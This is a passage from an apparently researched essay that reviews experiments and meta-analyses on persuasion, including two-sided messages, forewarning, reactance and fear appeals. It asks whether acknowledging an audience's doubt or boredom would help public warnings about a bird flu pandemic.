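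The ranges in the first two rows and all the chances in the last column come from this rough calculation. The range in the bottom row comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken. Even if the two-sided leaflet answers the doubt it raises, the agency should expect it to do worse than the one-sided leaflet about one time in four. The agency can test its own drafts to find out which does better, but it would need more than 600 people per version to reliably detect an average-sized gain.

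O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether message choices become dependable under specific conditions by recalculating the intervals for particular kinds of message or audience. Of 93 intervals with one condition specified, 90 still included both positive and negative values, as did 211 of 214 with two conditions specified. Of those 214, 28 concerned sidedness. The analysis covered only conditions that earlier researchers had happened to record, which may not have included boredom. Still, the results should lower confidence in any scheme for matching the right opening to each audience.

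The two exceptions among the 30 choices were a sales technique that briefly confuses people before offering them a simple reason to buy, and giving more evidence instead of less. Giving more evidence had an average effect of *r* = 0.225, with a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. The comparison is crude because the experiments covered different topics, but it suggests that a speaker with ten spare seconds would usually be more persuasive adding another fact about bird flu than conceding a point without answering it. Part of refutation's advantage may come from the same effect, since answering an objection adds evidence.

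O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that all these figures compare one message with another. Two effective messages can differ very little, so small differences do not show that warnings are useless.

The sidedness figures are also old. O'Keefe and Hoeken searched for meta-analyses through November 2019 and took the largest they could use on each topic, which for sidedness was still O'Keefe's from 1999. They left out Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising because it counted more than one result from the same participants. No later meta-analysis of comparable breadth appears to have replaced O'Keefe's. Experiments have continued on vaccines and other subjects, including *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* (Okuno, Arai and colleagues, 2022) and *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Xu, Yu and colleagues found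 that a correction worked better when it acknowledged a common concern and then refuted it, mainly because readers found its arguments more persuasive.

### Sceptics and people with firm opinions

Some recent experiments do find that the audience matters. In 2022 Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano reported three experiments on two-sided advertising in *When transparency pays off*. Only people who were more sceptical of advertising found the two-sided advertisements more credible than one-sided ones, and this raised their intention to buy. They trusted the two-sided advertisements as much as everyone else did. Less sceptical people trusted both kinds equally, and their intentions did not change.

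The admission helped one group without hurting the other, which is encouraging for a speaker with a mixed audience. But the people it helped were sceptical of advertising in general. They doubted the speaker's motives, but not necessarily the product. The closest match among people who ignore pandemic warnings is someone who thinks health agencies exaggerate to protect their budgets. Someone who trusts the agency but thinks pandemics are too rare to worry about has a different doubt, and candour will not remove it.

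In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021), Mengran Xu and Richard Petty of Ohio State University gave people with firm opinions messages that argued against their views on subjects such as gun control. The more a person's view rested on moral conviction, the more a two-sided message increased openness to the other position, compared with a one-sided message. This happened both on a subject that divides the public evenly and on one where most people agree. The advantage appeared only when the message respectfully acknowledged the reader's side. Young, who described the work for the British Psychological Society's research digest, advised advocates to clearly respect the reasons for the other view while arguing for their own.

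The pattern is not limited to moral subjects. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) reports the same pattern in three further studies with 963 people, using other measures of how strongly people held their opinions, including how certain they were.

These results are compatible with O'Keefe's, because which side people are on is separate from how firmly they hold their view. Two people can both oppose stockpiling food, one after thinking hard about it and the other on first hearing the idea. Xu and Petty's work suggests that acknowledging doubts does more to persuade the first than the second. That makes the approach less promising for low-salience risks, where most people's opinions are weak. With bird flu, a speaker would gain most with the small minority who have already decided that the warnings are nonsense.

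People can also become more open to a position without agreeing with it. Xu and Petty asked people how open they were to the opposing position and found an increase, but no change in their attitudes. They reasonably regard openness as a step towards changing one's mind, but it doesn't always lead to that change. The experimenters in the 2026 homeopathy paper discussed below add that some of the openness questions measure little more than whether people liked the message. If people like a warning more but don't believe it more, there is some benefit, perhaps that they will listen more readily next time, but the warning hasn't warned them any better.

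### Whether to concede first or last

The usual advice is to begin with the acknowledgement. A few experimenters have tested where it should go. In another set of experiments, on face masks among other things, Xu and Petty found that people were more open when the acknowledgement came at the end of the message. Other researchers have found the opposite. During the pandemic, for instance, a message that challenged people's views on in-person classes changed more minds when it came after one that affirmed those views.

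*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,124 people in Germany who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. They read two short texts, in an order that varied between people. One text described individual studies that seemed to support homeopathy, and the other explained the scientific consensus that the evidence as a whole shows it to be no more effective than a placebo. After each text, everyone rated how far they trusted research on homeopathy.

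In the first experiment, people who saw the supportive studies first were 16 percentage points more likely to say afterward that homeopathy does not work than people who saw the consensus first. In the second experiment, the gap was 15 points. At that point, the results looked like good evidence for opening with the audience's side.

In the third experiment, with 516 people, some participants now read the two texts without rating their trust in between, and the order made no significant difference to them. Among those who did give ratings, the gap between the two orders was 18 points. The experimenters think that giving a rating commits people to it. A believer who has just read about favourable studies tends to rate the research as trustworthy, and then finds it awkward to dismiss the same research when it contradicts his belief. A believer who reads the consensus first can call the research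 unreliable. The ratings fit this account. After the first text, trust averaged 5.61 out of 7 among people who had read the supportive studies and 5.01 among those who had read the consensus.

A speaker in a meeting could imitate this by asking the audience what they think of flu researchers before presenting the alarming evidence. A leaflet cannot do this, and a radio announcer can only hope that listeners answer in their heads.

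The third experiment also included people who read only the consensus. More of them gave up their belief in homeopathy than in any of the four two-sided groups. The difference was significant for every group except the one that read the supportive studies first and then rated its trust. The two-sided texts outweighed the supportive studies with the broader evidence, but they also told believers about research in their favour that some may not have known. Mentioning 1976 to someone who has never heard of it carries the same risk, although the people in this experiment firmly disagreed with the speaker. The result is also a reason for caution about the ranking that Allen and O'Keefe found, because giving an audience a good reason to doubt and then a better reason to believe can still leave them less convinced than the better reason alone.

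The experimenters think their results differ from Xu and Petty's because readers in Xu and Petty's mask experiment were forewarned. The version with the acknowledgement first began by saying that the writer was about to explain why masks are important, so readers knew the message's position before they reached the acknowledgement of their own. A conventional validating opening can forewarn people in the same way. Putting the acknowledgement last avoids this, but it can't prevent irritation at the start.

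### Arguments are not feelings

Nearly all these experiments tested messages that acknowledge an opposing argument, such as a flaw in the product or a study that points the other way. The results are therefore relevant to the two bird flu warnings that mention 1976. Neither of O'Keefe's averages applies to the warnings that call flu a dull subject or say that doubt is understandable, because those warnings contain no opposing argument.

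Xu and Petty's finding about respect comes closer to a validating opening, since it suggests that a speaker's attitude towards the audience matters as well as her reasoning. But they showed respect for opinions that people held firmly and could defend, not for a feeling such as boredom.

A speaker who opens with the familiar "You have heard this before, and you have reason to be sceptical" acknowledges the audience's doubt and mentions a reason for it without saying what it is. Listeners who can think of a reason will supply their own, perhaps a better one than the speaker had in mind, and the speaker may then answer a different objection.

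## Experiments that acknowledge reluctance, annoyance or boredom

Some openings acknowledge how the audience is likely to react without mentioning any opposing argument. Researchers have tested sentences that predict disagreement, admit a flaw, warn people that they may get angry or remind them that they can refuse. Most of these sentences don't call the reaction understandable, so they are not quite validating openings, but they come much closer than anything in the research on two-sided messages.

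### Predicting that people will disagree

Eric Knowles, a psychologist at the University of Arkansas, studied how to persuade people by weakening their reasons to refuse instead of adding reasons to accept. One way is to acknowledge their resistance. Knowles and Linn (2004), in *Alpha and Omega Strategies for Change*, group this with reverse psychology, because both accept people's resistance and try to redirect it.

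The University of Arkansas' *How Can You Resist?* describes an experiment in which Knowles gave 300 undergraduates a made-up quotation from a dean and asked them to rate their agreement from 1 to 9. Half read that if students pay a little more tuition, they get a much better education. The other half read the same claim with "I know you won't want to agree with this, but" in front of it. Agreement averaged slightly above 2 for the plain version and more than a point higher with the acknowledgement, so the students still disagreed, but less strongly. Knowles thinks people feel less need to go over their objections when they see that the speaker already knows about them.

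If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is a guess, the gap would be at least *d* = 0.5. That is three times the average gain O'Keefe found from answering an objection, and it came from ten words that offered no evidence. A single experiment that tested one sentence on one topic is weak evidence for so large an effect, and Knowles and Linn list the work only as a 2002 conference paper. The comparison group also read no preface. A dean who bluntly tells students to pay more may sound rude, and a neutral preface might have softened the claim just as well.

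The students also had an opinion to acknowledge, since higher tuition would cost them money and most of them clearly opposed it. Someone who has never thought about bird flu has no such opinion, so "I know you won't want to agree with this" would be wrong about them.

### Admitting that something is dull

People can also acknowledge a fault in themselves or in something they have made, which psychologists call negative acknowledgement. Ward and Brenner (2006) tested this in three studies in *Accentuate The Negative*. Readers rated a paragraph as clearer when it came with an admission that it was confusing. Listeners rated a foreign speaker's voice as clearer when he acknowledged his strong accent. People also thought better of a hypothetical college applicant's mediocre grades when the applicant admitted to them. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, in *No product is perfect*, found that admitting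 a fault also improves people's overall opinion of what they are judging.

Tam and colleagues (2023) found that expecting a lecture to be boring makes it more boring. By analogy, an agency that admits flu is a dull subject might make its leaflet seem more dull, not less.

Both results may be right. Warning readers that a paragraph is confusing can lower their expectations, so that they find it easier than they feared. But a student who expects to be bored may stop paying attention and never find out whether the lecture was any good. People who pick up a leaflet are probably more like the students, because nothing obliges them to read to the end.

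The agency could avoid this problem by admitting a fault of its own rather than one in the subject. For example, it could say "Our leaflets about flu have been dull", which is probably true and gives nobody a reason to think that flu doesn't matter.

### Warning people that they may get annoyed

In 2015, Richards and Banas adapted inoculation to prepare people to resist their own annoyance rather than someone else's argument. They first told people that the coming message might make them feel pushed, then gave them a reason not to let that feeling affect their judgement.

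*Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication* (Karlsson, Mäki and colleagues, 2024) describes promising early results. In Richards and Banas's research, people who read an opening meant to reduce reactance before a message about drinking less alcohol felt less reactance and intended to drink less. Richards and colleagues followed this up with two experiments in 2017. In one, 181 people read a message about responsible drinking, and a long opening that dwelt on the threat of reactance made them more reactant. In the other, 159 people read about soft drinks, and a short opening reduced their reactance only when the message itself avoided pressing language.

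Other researchers have had mixed results. In *Revisiting the effects of an inoculation treatment on psychological reactance* (2022), Clayton, Compton and colleagues showed dogmatic anti-vaping messages to people who had used e-cigarettes, and recorded their bodily responses as well as their answers. They largely confirmed that the opening reduces reactance, though Karlsson and colleagues note that it did not change intentions to vape. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011) reports that forewarning people about their own reactance made them more reactant, while inoculating them had no effect. Both openings seemed to make the message slightly less likely to backfire among women and more likely among men.

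Karlsson and colleagues were the first to try the technique on a vaccine message. They recruited 710 adults in Finland through Facebook and asked them to imagine an outbreak of an invented disease, green fever. About half read an opening based on the short one from 2017. It warned that some people might feel the text was limiting their freedom, and asked them to "try not to let this affect your judgment". It also said that the message could be good even if its presentation made them angry. Everyone then read one of three leaflets, which offered the vaccine, recommended it or demanded that people take it.

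The opening did not reliably reduce reactance. The average difference in willingness to get vaccinated was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.12 (calculated from the standard error), so the opening had at most a small benefit on average.

Participants next read about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. Afterwards, 7.2% of those who had seen the opening (about 26 people) were less willing to get vaccinated than before, compared with 2.9% of the others (about 10 people). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only weak evidence of harm.

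The experiment was not an ideal test. Women made up 87% of the sample, and two-thirds of the participants had a university degree. The leaflets also provoked little reactance (an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5), so the opening had little to reduce.

Inoculating people against annoyance also differs from validating it. Validation ("It is natural to be tired of warnings") lets readers keep the feeling, whereas inoculation ("try not to let this affect your judgment") encourages them to set it aside. The failures of inoculation therefore don't show that validation would fail, but they do suggest that talking to people about their annoyance, especially at length, can annoy them.

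### Revealing the message in advance

A validating opening can also act as forewarning. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which researchers told some people to expect a message against their own opinion, then compared their opinions with those of people who were not told. In the table, a positive *d* means that forewarned people moved towards the message more than the comparison group.

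| When people gave their opinions | Compared with | Studies | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | People with no forewarning | 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| After the message | People who got the message alone | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| After the message, on a topic that mattered to them | People who got the message alone | 6 | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 |
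| After the message, on a topic that mattered less | People who got the message alone | 6 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| After a distracting task and then the message | People who got the message alone | 3 | 0.20 | −0.11 to 0.50 |
| After the message | People who got neither | 7 | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.37 |

People who were still waiting for the message moved towards its position. Wood and Quinn think they did this to avoid feeling gullible later, since agreeing early makes it look as if nobody persuaded them. The shift disappeared when the researchers announced that the message was cancelled. Once people had received the message, forewarning made it less persuasive, though people who got both a forewarning and a message still ended up closer to the speaker's view than people who got neither.

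Personal importance made a great difference. Researchers usually varied it by telling students that a new university policy, such as a compulsory final exam, would take effect either soon or years later. People who regard a pandemic as remote are like the students whose exam was years away, so a validating opening may do little harm by revealing what is coming. A backlash is most likely among people who already care about the subject and disagree with the message.

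However, one of the six experiments that varied topic importance used a health precaution, annual X-rays for tuberculosis, as the less important topic. Forewarning reduced persuasion on that topic by *d* = 0.62, although each group had only 22 people. In seven other studies on less important topics, the average loss was 0.23.

Speakers can't avoid the problem by hiding their wish to persuade. Telling people only the topic and the speaker's position reduced persuasion about as much (−0.42) as telling them only that someone would try to persuade them (−0.45). The effect seems to come from people thinking up objections before the message begins. It disappeared when researchers gave people a distracting task before the message, and it was −0.64 when they asked people to write down their thoughts. An opening that leads straight into the evidence gives listeners little time to think up objections.

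Timing may also explain why the dean's preface helped. Tuition mattered to the students, so we would expect a strong backlash based on Wood and Quinn's figures, but the acknowledgement and the claim came in the same sentence.

### Removing pressure

One hope is that validating openings will reduce reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Human Communication Research*, covers 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language produced more reactance than gentler language (*r* = 0.20), and angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23). These results don't show whether validation helps, because the meta-analysis compared forceful with gentle wording, and a message can be gentle without acknowledging anybody's feelings.

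The results allow a rough estimate of how much a calming opening could increase persuasion. Pressing language raised anger by *r* = 0.21. If anger makes people resist, removing all of that extra anger would increase persuasion by about 0.21 × 0.23, or *r* = 0.05. The same calculation for negative thoughts about the message adds at most 0.03. The total, *r* = 0.08, happens to equal O'Keefe's average gain from answering an objection. It is probably too high, because some people get angry when they already disagree, and calming them would not change their minds. A speaker whose message sounds bossy can also reword it, which removes the cause of the anger and takes no extra time.

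Karlsson and colleagues' leaflets show that a message can raise reactance with little effect on persuasion. The demanding leaflet raised reactance by 0.56 standard deviations compared with the one that recommended the vaccine, but it lowered willingness by only 0.12, a difference that could easily be chance. The demanding leaflet made people prone to reactance less willing and others more willing.

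### Small requests and beliefs about danger

The best-known way to remove pressure from a request is to remind people that they can refuse. For example, someone asks a stranger for bus fare and adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse." Christopher Carpenter, a communication professor at Western Illinois University, published a meta-analysis of the technique in 2013. It covered 42 studies and about 22,000 people, according to Vice's *Get What You Want from People*. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reports that the technique doubled the chance that people would say yes.

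A newer analysis, *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), gives reason to doubt this. It pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of *g* = 0.44, a measure almost identical to *d*. On the usual bell-curve assumption, that would raise the share who agree to a request from 10% to about 20%, which fits Carpenter's doubling. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, enough to raise the share from 10% to about 12%. The confidence interval for those seven ran from −0.18 to 0.40, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or nearly as large as the overall average. The analysis also found that most of the recent studies were too small to detect the effect Carpenter had reported, and that the published results would probably replicate poorly.

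Even if the technique works, it works on favours, such as giving a stranger bus fare, where the person asked has to answer at once and the cost is small. Fillon and colleagues found a stronger effect face to face, where refusing is presumably most awkward. People don't believe in a pandemic as a favour, and telling readers that they are free to doubt the danger gives them no reason to believe in it. It may also sound like an admission that the evidence is weak.

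The reminder of freedom might fit better with the precautions at the end of a warning, such as arranging childcare, because those are requests. Karlsson and colleagues tested a similar message in vaccination leaflets. Their mildest leaflet told people that the decision to get vaccinated was "entirely up to you", and the middle one recommended the vaccine. The two did not differ reliably in the reactance they provoked or in people's willingness to get vaccinated. The researchers note that Finland has no compulsory vaccines for the general population, so people may have read a recommendation as voluntary anyway. The reminder may help only when people have some reason to think they lack a choice.

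These experiments mostly measured compliance, annoyance, intentions or opinions of the speaker. They rarely measured belief that a danger is likely or severe, which a bird flu warning usually has to change first. Knowles's test comes closest because he measured agreement with a claim, but the claim was about the value of tuition.

### Audiences who are tired of the subject

When people are tired of warnings, regaining their attention may matter more than calming their irritation. In *Message fatigue and resistance to antibinge drinking messages*, Quick and Skurka asked 783 university students to read a message against binge drinking. Students who were more tired of such messages paid less attention to this one and felt more reactance, but only inattention was associated with lower ratings of its effectiveness. The researchers surveyed the students only once, so the results can't show that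 fatigue caused the inattention.

Knowles takes a similar view of apathy in the University of Arkansas' *Psychologist Teaches State Department Officials Art of Persuading Skeptical Audiences*. He recommends acknowledging resistance when people argue and protest, but treats apathy as a very different problem. Some people are apathetic because they have no stake in the matter. More often, he thinks, they first argue against a message they can't accept, find that arguing does no good, and then tune out. His research indicates that by then, the quality of the speaker's argument doesn't affect their opinions.

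He recommends surprising bored people. For example, a neighbourhood association might put up a speed limit sign that reads 14½ miles per hour instead of 15. He concedes that such tricks may not work on large audiences, but thinks that stating an argument in a novel way can bring people's attention back. So the researcher behind the most encouraging test of acknowledgement does not recommend it for bored people. Telling people that they have heard a warning before is also unlikely to surprise them.

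Another of Knowles's experiments suggests that repetition affects sceptics differently. He had 150 students watch and criticise advertisements for seven unfamiliar political candidates. Students who began with an open mind seemed to use up their resistance over the series. Those who were suspicious of politicians from the start became more critical with each advertisement, and disliked the last candidate intensely. If people respond to health warnings in the same way, most would object less to the seventh bird flu warning and doubters would object more. An opening that says everyone is tired of the subject would be true of both groups, but only the doubters would be ready to argue.

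None of these experiments tested a warning that began by telling people who were tired of hearing about a danger that their tiredness was understandable. A researcher could first measure how tired people were of the subject, then randomly assign them to read the core warning alone, the warning after a neutral sentence, or the warning after "You have heard this before, and it is natural to be tired of it." She would need to let them stop reading whenever they liked, and record how long they read as well as what they believed afterwards.

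## What fear appeals do, and what a validating opening could change

The core bird flu warning is a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. A validating opening lasts only a few seconds, so what it can achieve depends on how people react to the frightening part that follows.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed an influential account of these reactions, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). She wanted to explain why fear appeals sometimes fail. She took the central idea from Howard Leventhal, who argued in 1970 that people under threat may try to control the danger or their own fear. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), she applied the model to warnings about health and the environment.

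In Witte's model, a woman who reads a warning first judges how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (her susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, the warning has no further effect on her. If it seems serious and likely, she becomes frightened and then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

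If a person frightened by a warning thinks the recommended action would work and that she can manage it, she controls the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise she controls her fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the risk or rejecting the message. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies this to drivers. A driver who believes she can stop texting puts the phone away, while one who doesn't may convince herself that she texts safely.

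Fear control can look like boredom or scepticism. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach in 1953 described anxious people who stopped paying attention, turned on the communicator, forgot the message, lost interest in the topic or denied that it mattered. A man who tells a pollster that the media are exaggerating bird flu may therefore be calm and unconvinced, or he may be frightened and see nothing he could do about it, a state Sandman calls denial.

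### How much a threat persuades

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 separate samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received something less frightening. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by *d* = 0.29 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

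The comparison groups varied widely. When an experiment had more than one, the researchers preferred people who had received no message, then a neutral message, then a weaker threat. The average of 0.29 therefore combines the effect of raising a subject at all with the effect of making the message more frightening. A health agency that has already decided to publish a flu leaflet needs to know only the second effect.

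O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded the analysis from their review for this reason. They used 48 comparisons of a strong threat with a weak one, covering 6,432 people, and found that the strong threat did better by an average of *r* = 0.10, or about *d* = 0.20. The prediction interval ran from *r* = −0.40 to 0.55. If effects follow a bell curve, the more frightening leaflet would do better about two times in three.

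Past a certain point, making a message more frightening doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had used at least three levels of threat, and the highest level was no more persuasive than the middle one (*d* = −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). One of these samples, a group of 59 people who had already had a tetanus vaccination, had an extreme result of −2.58. Leaving it out moves the simple average from −0.06 to 0.06, which is still close to zero.

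Frightening people is also easier than persuading them. In the 71 samples where fear was measured, the appeals raised it by a full standard deviation but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, but that the effect is small and fear appeals are no panacea. On the usual bell-curve assumption, the probability would double only for rare actions. An effect of 0.29 would raise the share of people who act from 1% to 2%, but from 10% to only 16%.

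These averages may overstate how well fear appeals work when the subject is dull. Participants were 23 on average, and people in an experiment usually read what the experimenter gives them. One of the pooled experiments, by Beck and Davis (1978), separated people by interest in the topic. The fear appeal changed attitudes by 1.03 among interested people and by −0.05 among uninterested people. With only 31 people in each group, chance could almost explain the gap, but the result is discouraging for anyone warning an uninterested audience.

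### The dispute about threats without a remedy

Public health organisations disagree about whether to use fear appeals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they are ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Much of the debate among researchers is about threats presented without efficacy information, meaning information that a protective action works and that the audience can carry it out.

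Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong threats changed behaviour the most when paired with strong efficacy information and produced the most defensive responses when paired with weak efficacy information, which is consistent with Witte's model. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were stricter about which studies they included in *Threatening communication*. Peters explained on the website Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviewers had chosen their studies too loosely. In his view, an experiment can show whether fear works only if the researchers also raised people's confidence that they could remove the threat.

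Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy information changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). This suggests that a frightening message with no remedy does not change behaviour, and on Witte's model it may backfire by leading people to control their fear rather than the danger.

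The larger meta-analyses support part of this. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals with an efficacy statement were about twice as persuasive as those without one, but that even those without one had a positive effect on average. They found no condition in which fear appeals backfired. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour and examined self-efficacy and response-efficacy information separately.

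| Analysis | Efficacy information | Effect of the fear appeal with it (*d*) | Effect without it (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any kind | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The audience can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Peters and colleagues (behaviour only) | Both kinds | 0.31 | No reliable effect |

Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people the recommended action works made a clear difference but telling them they could do it did not, which contradicts Witte's claim that people need both. However, only one of the 84 reports they used varied self-efficacy information on its own, so they could not test its effect properly.

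The finding that fear appeals do not backfire is about averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval shows that a stronger threat can easily do worse than a weaker one in a particular campaign. The finding is also about what the messages contained, while Peters and colleagues care about what the audience believed. A leaflet that omits efficacy information may still reach a reader who is already sure that she can wash her hands. To test a true lack of efficacy, researchers have to find or create people who feel helpless.

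Bigsby and Albarracín found eight comparisons in which the fear appeal told people that the recommended action was both difficult and ineffective. Those appeals still did slightly better than a weaker message or no message (*d* = 0.17). This counts against the prediction that such appeals backfire, but the groups included only 543 people in total.

Individual experiments have produced sharply different results. Wong and Cappella (2009) found that a threat raised intentions by 0.81 when people also received efficacy information and not at all (−0.01) when they did not, as Witte would predict. Wurtele and Maddux (1987), who tried to persuade women to exercise, found that a threat raised intentions by 1.42 without efficacy information but by only 0.75 with a statement that exercise works. Wong and Cappella's result, which fits Witte's model, deserves more weight because they had nearly 280 people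 in each comparison, while Wurtele and Maddux had 40.

Efficacy information and threats also make little difference to people who already hold the beliefs a message promotes. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment during the pandemic in which about 370 people read either a more threatening or a less threatening article. The more threatening version raised their sense of threat slightly, from 16.5 to 16.9 points, and did not change their intentions to follow the precautions. With remote risks, by contrast, the audience's sense of threat starts low and has plenty of room to rise.

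There is still little evidence on how fear appeals affect behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

### Where a validating opening could enter the model

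Opening with "You may doubt that a pandemic will ever happen, and that is understandable" affects how readers judge their susceptibility, which is already the weakest part of a warning about a remote risk. A reader who takes the sentence as an admission that a pandemic is unlikely may dismiss the threat before reaching any advice. Susceptibility may also matter more than severity in a fear appeal. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that stressed only susceptibility had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only severity, although the 0.43 figure comes from just 20 samples and is imprecise.

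A validating opening could prevent defensive responses. Witte and Allen count reactance among the ways people control their fear, and a reader who feels respected may be less inclined to attack the source of the warning. But the opening comes before the frightening facts, so it can calm only the fear or irritation that people bring from earlier warnings. It may also validate the wrong feeling. If a frightened man has convinced himself that bird flu is boring, hearing from the agency that his boredom is natural makes his defence more comfortable. Even an opening that acknowledged his fear would not tell him what to do, so he would still have a reason to control that fear.

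Sympathy can also make people feel less capable. Smalec and Klingle (2000) wrote messages urging people with bulimia to seek help, and they designed one version to lower self-efficacy. It told readers "I know it's not going to be easy for you" and said that talking to a stranger would probably be difficult. A kind speaker might well say this too, and Sandman's advice to show apathetic people that you know your request is a burden comes close to it. In ten comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín found, fear appeals that stressed the difficulty of the action had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.31 for appeals that did not mention ability, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. A speaker who sympathises with the audience's burden should probably add at once that the task is manageable.

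Admitting the limits of the precaution itself looks safer. Some fear appeals included a warning that the recommended action could fail, for example that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. Their average effect was 0.23, about the same as the 0.18 for appeals that did not mention whether the action worked. If a listener doubts that washing her hands would help, the speaker can admit that it protects her only partially and then explain how it lowers her risk. This answers her objection and also provides response efficacy information.

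These routes are mostly guesses, because the combination of threat and acknowledgement is largely untested. O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed threat strength separately from whether a message was one-sided or two-sided, and neither Tannenbaum and colleagues nor Bigsby and Albarracín recorded whether a fear appeal acknowledged doubt. The Finnish vaccine experiment described earlier tested messages with and without an opening about annoyance at three degrees of pressure, but all its participants imagined the same outbreak, so it did not compare levels of threat.

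A direct test would need at least four versions of a warning, with a weak or a strong threat and with or without the validating opening. Researchers could then see whether the opening helps or harms more as the threat grows. They would need about 800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 between the opening's effects on weak and strong warnings. They should also measure perceived susceptibility and defensive responses, since an opening could lower both and leave intentions unchanged.

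### Adding an action to the flu warning

The core flu warning already recommends arranging childcare and washing hands, but it never says that either would help, so by Bigsby and Albarracín's rules it contains no efficacy information. A writer with a few spare seconds could add the opening that calls flu a dull subject. Or she could leave the opening out and add these constructed sentences at the end:

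> Phone a relative or neighbour tonight and settle who would look after your children. If the schools close, you will have help while other parents are still looking for it.

The reader can picture finishing the phone call, and in the second sentence she learns what she would gain. She also has to make the call only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were about twice as effective for one-time actions (0.43) as for repeated ones (0.21), which favours the phone call over the hand-washing.

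The table shows each change's likely effect on a reader's intention to prepare, in points on the same 1-to-7 scale as the earlier examples. The figures come from different sets of experiments, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Change to the core warning | Estimated effect (*d*) | Points on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the action works | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Mention 1976 and answer it | 0.16 | 0.24 |
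| Mention 1976 and leave it unanswered | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Call flu a dull subject | Unknown; at most about 0.16 if it removed all reactance | At most 0.24 |
| Call doubt understandable | Unknown | Unknown |

The 0.17 difference between fear appeals with and without response efficacy information comes from Bigsby and Albarracín's main analysis, and it may be too low. In 19 comparisons where researchers varied efficacy information within the same experiment, it raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, or about 1.2 points on the scale. But some of the comparison groups in those experiments had read that the action was difficult or useless, which no health agency would print, so the gain for a real leaflet is probably between the two figures.

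The phone call would not help every reader. Someone who is sure that no pandemic will come has no reason to make it, and Peters and colleagues found that efficacy information changes behaviour only when the threat is high. Answering the objection about 1976 could help him more. The call also would not reassure a mother whose main fear is that her children will die, because it solves a childcare problem but does not make the infection less dangerous. In 2005 the agency had no vaccine to offer her, and hand-washing gives only partial protection.

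Some warnings offer even less. For example, individuals can do little to protect themselves from many of the risks of advanced AI. Witte's model predicts that people who find such a warning convincing will tend to control their fear, and a validating opening can't give them a way to protect themselves.

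## Vaccine and pandemic warnings tested in experiments

In 2005 health agencies could warn of a flu pandemic but had no vaccine to offer against it. In most later experiments on health warnings, a vaccine already exists and researchers test how to talk about its faults, usually during a real or imaginary outbreak. An American dissertation from 2008 is closer to the bird flu problem because it tested messages about a flu pandemic that had not happened.

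### A flu pandemic that had not happened

Karen Hilyard, then a doctoral student at the University of Georgia, had worked with health officials who were uneasy about two instructions in the American pandemic plan. The government would ask people to stay away from work, school and church for up to six weeks, but also to come to a clinic or school gymnasium to collect medicine and food. The officials feared that people would notice the contradiction and follow neither instruction. In *Two-Sided Messages and Pandemic Flu* (2008), Hilyard tested whether admitting the contradiction would help.

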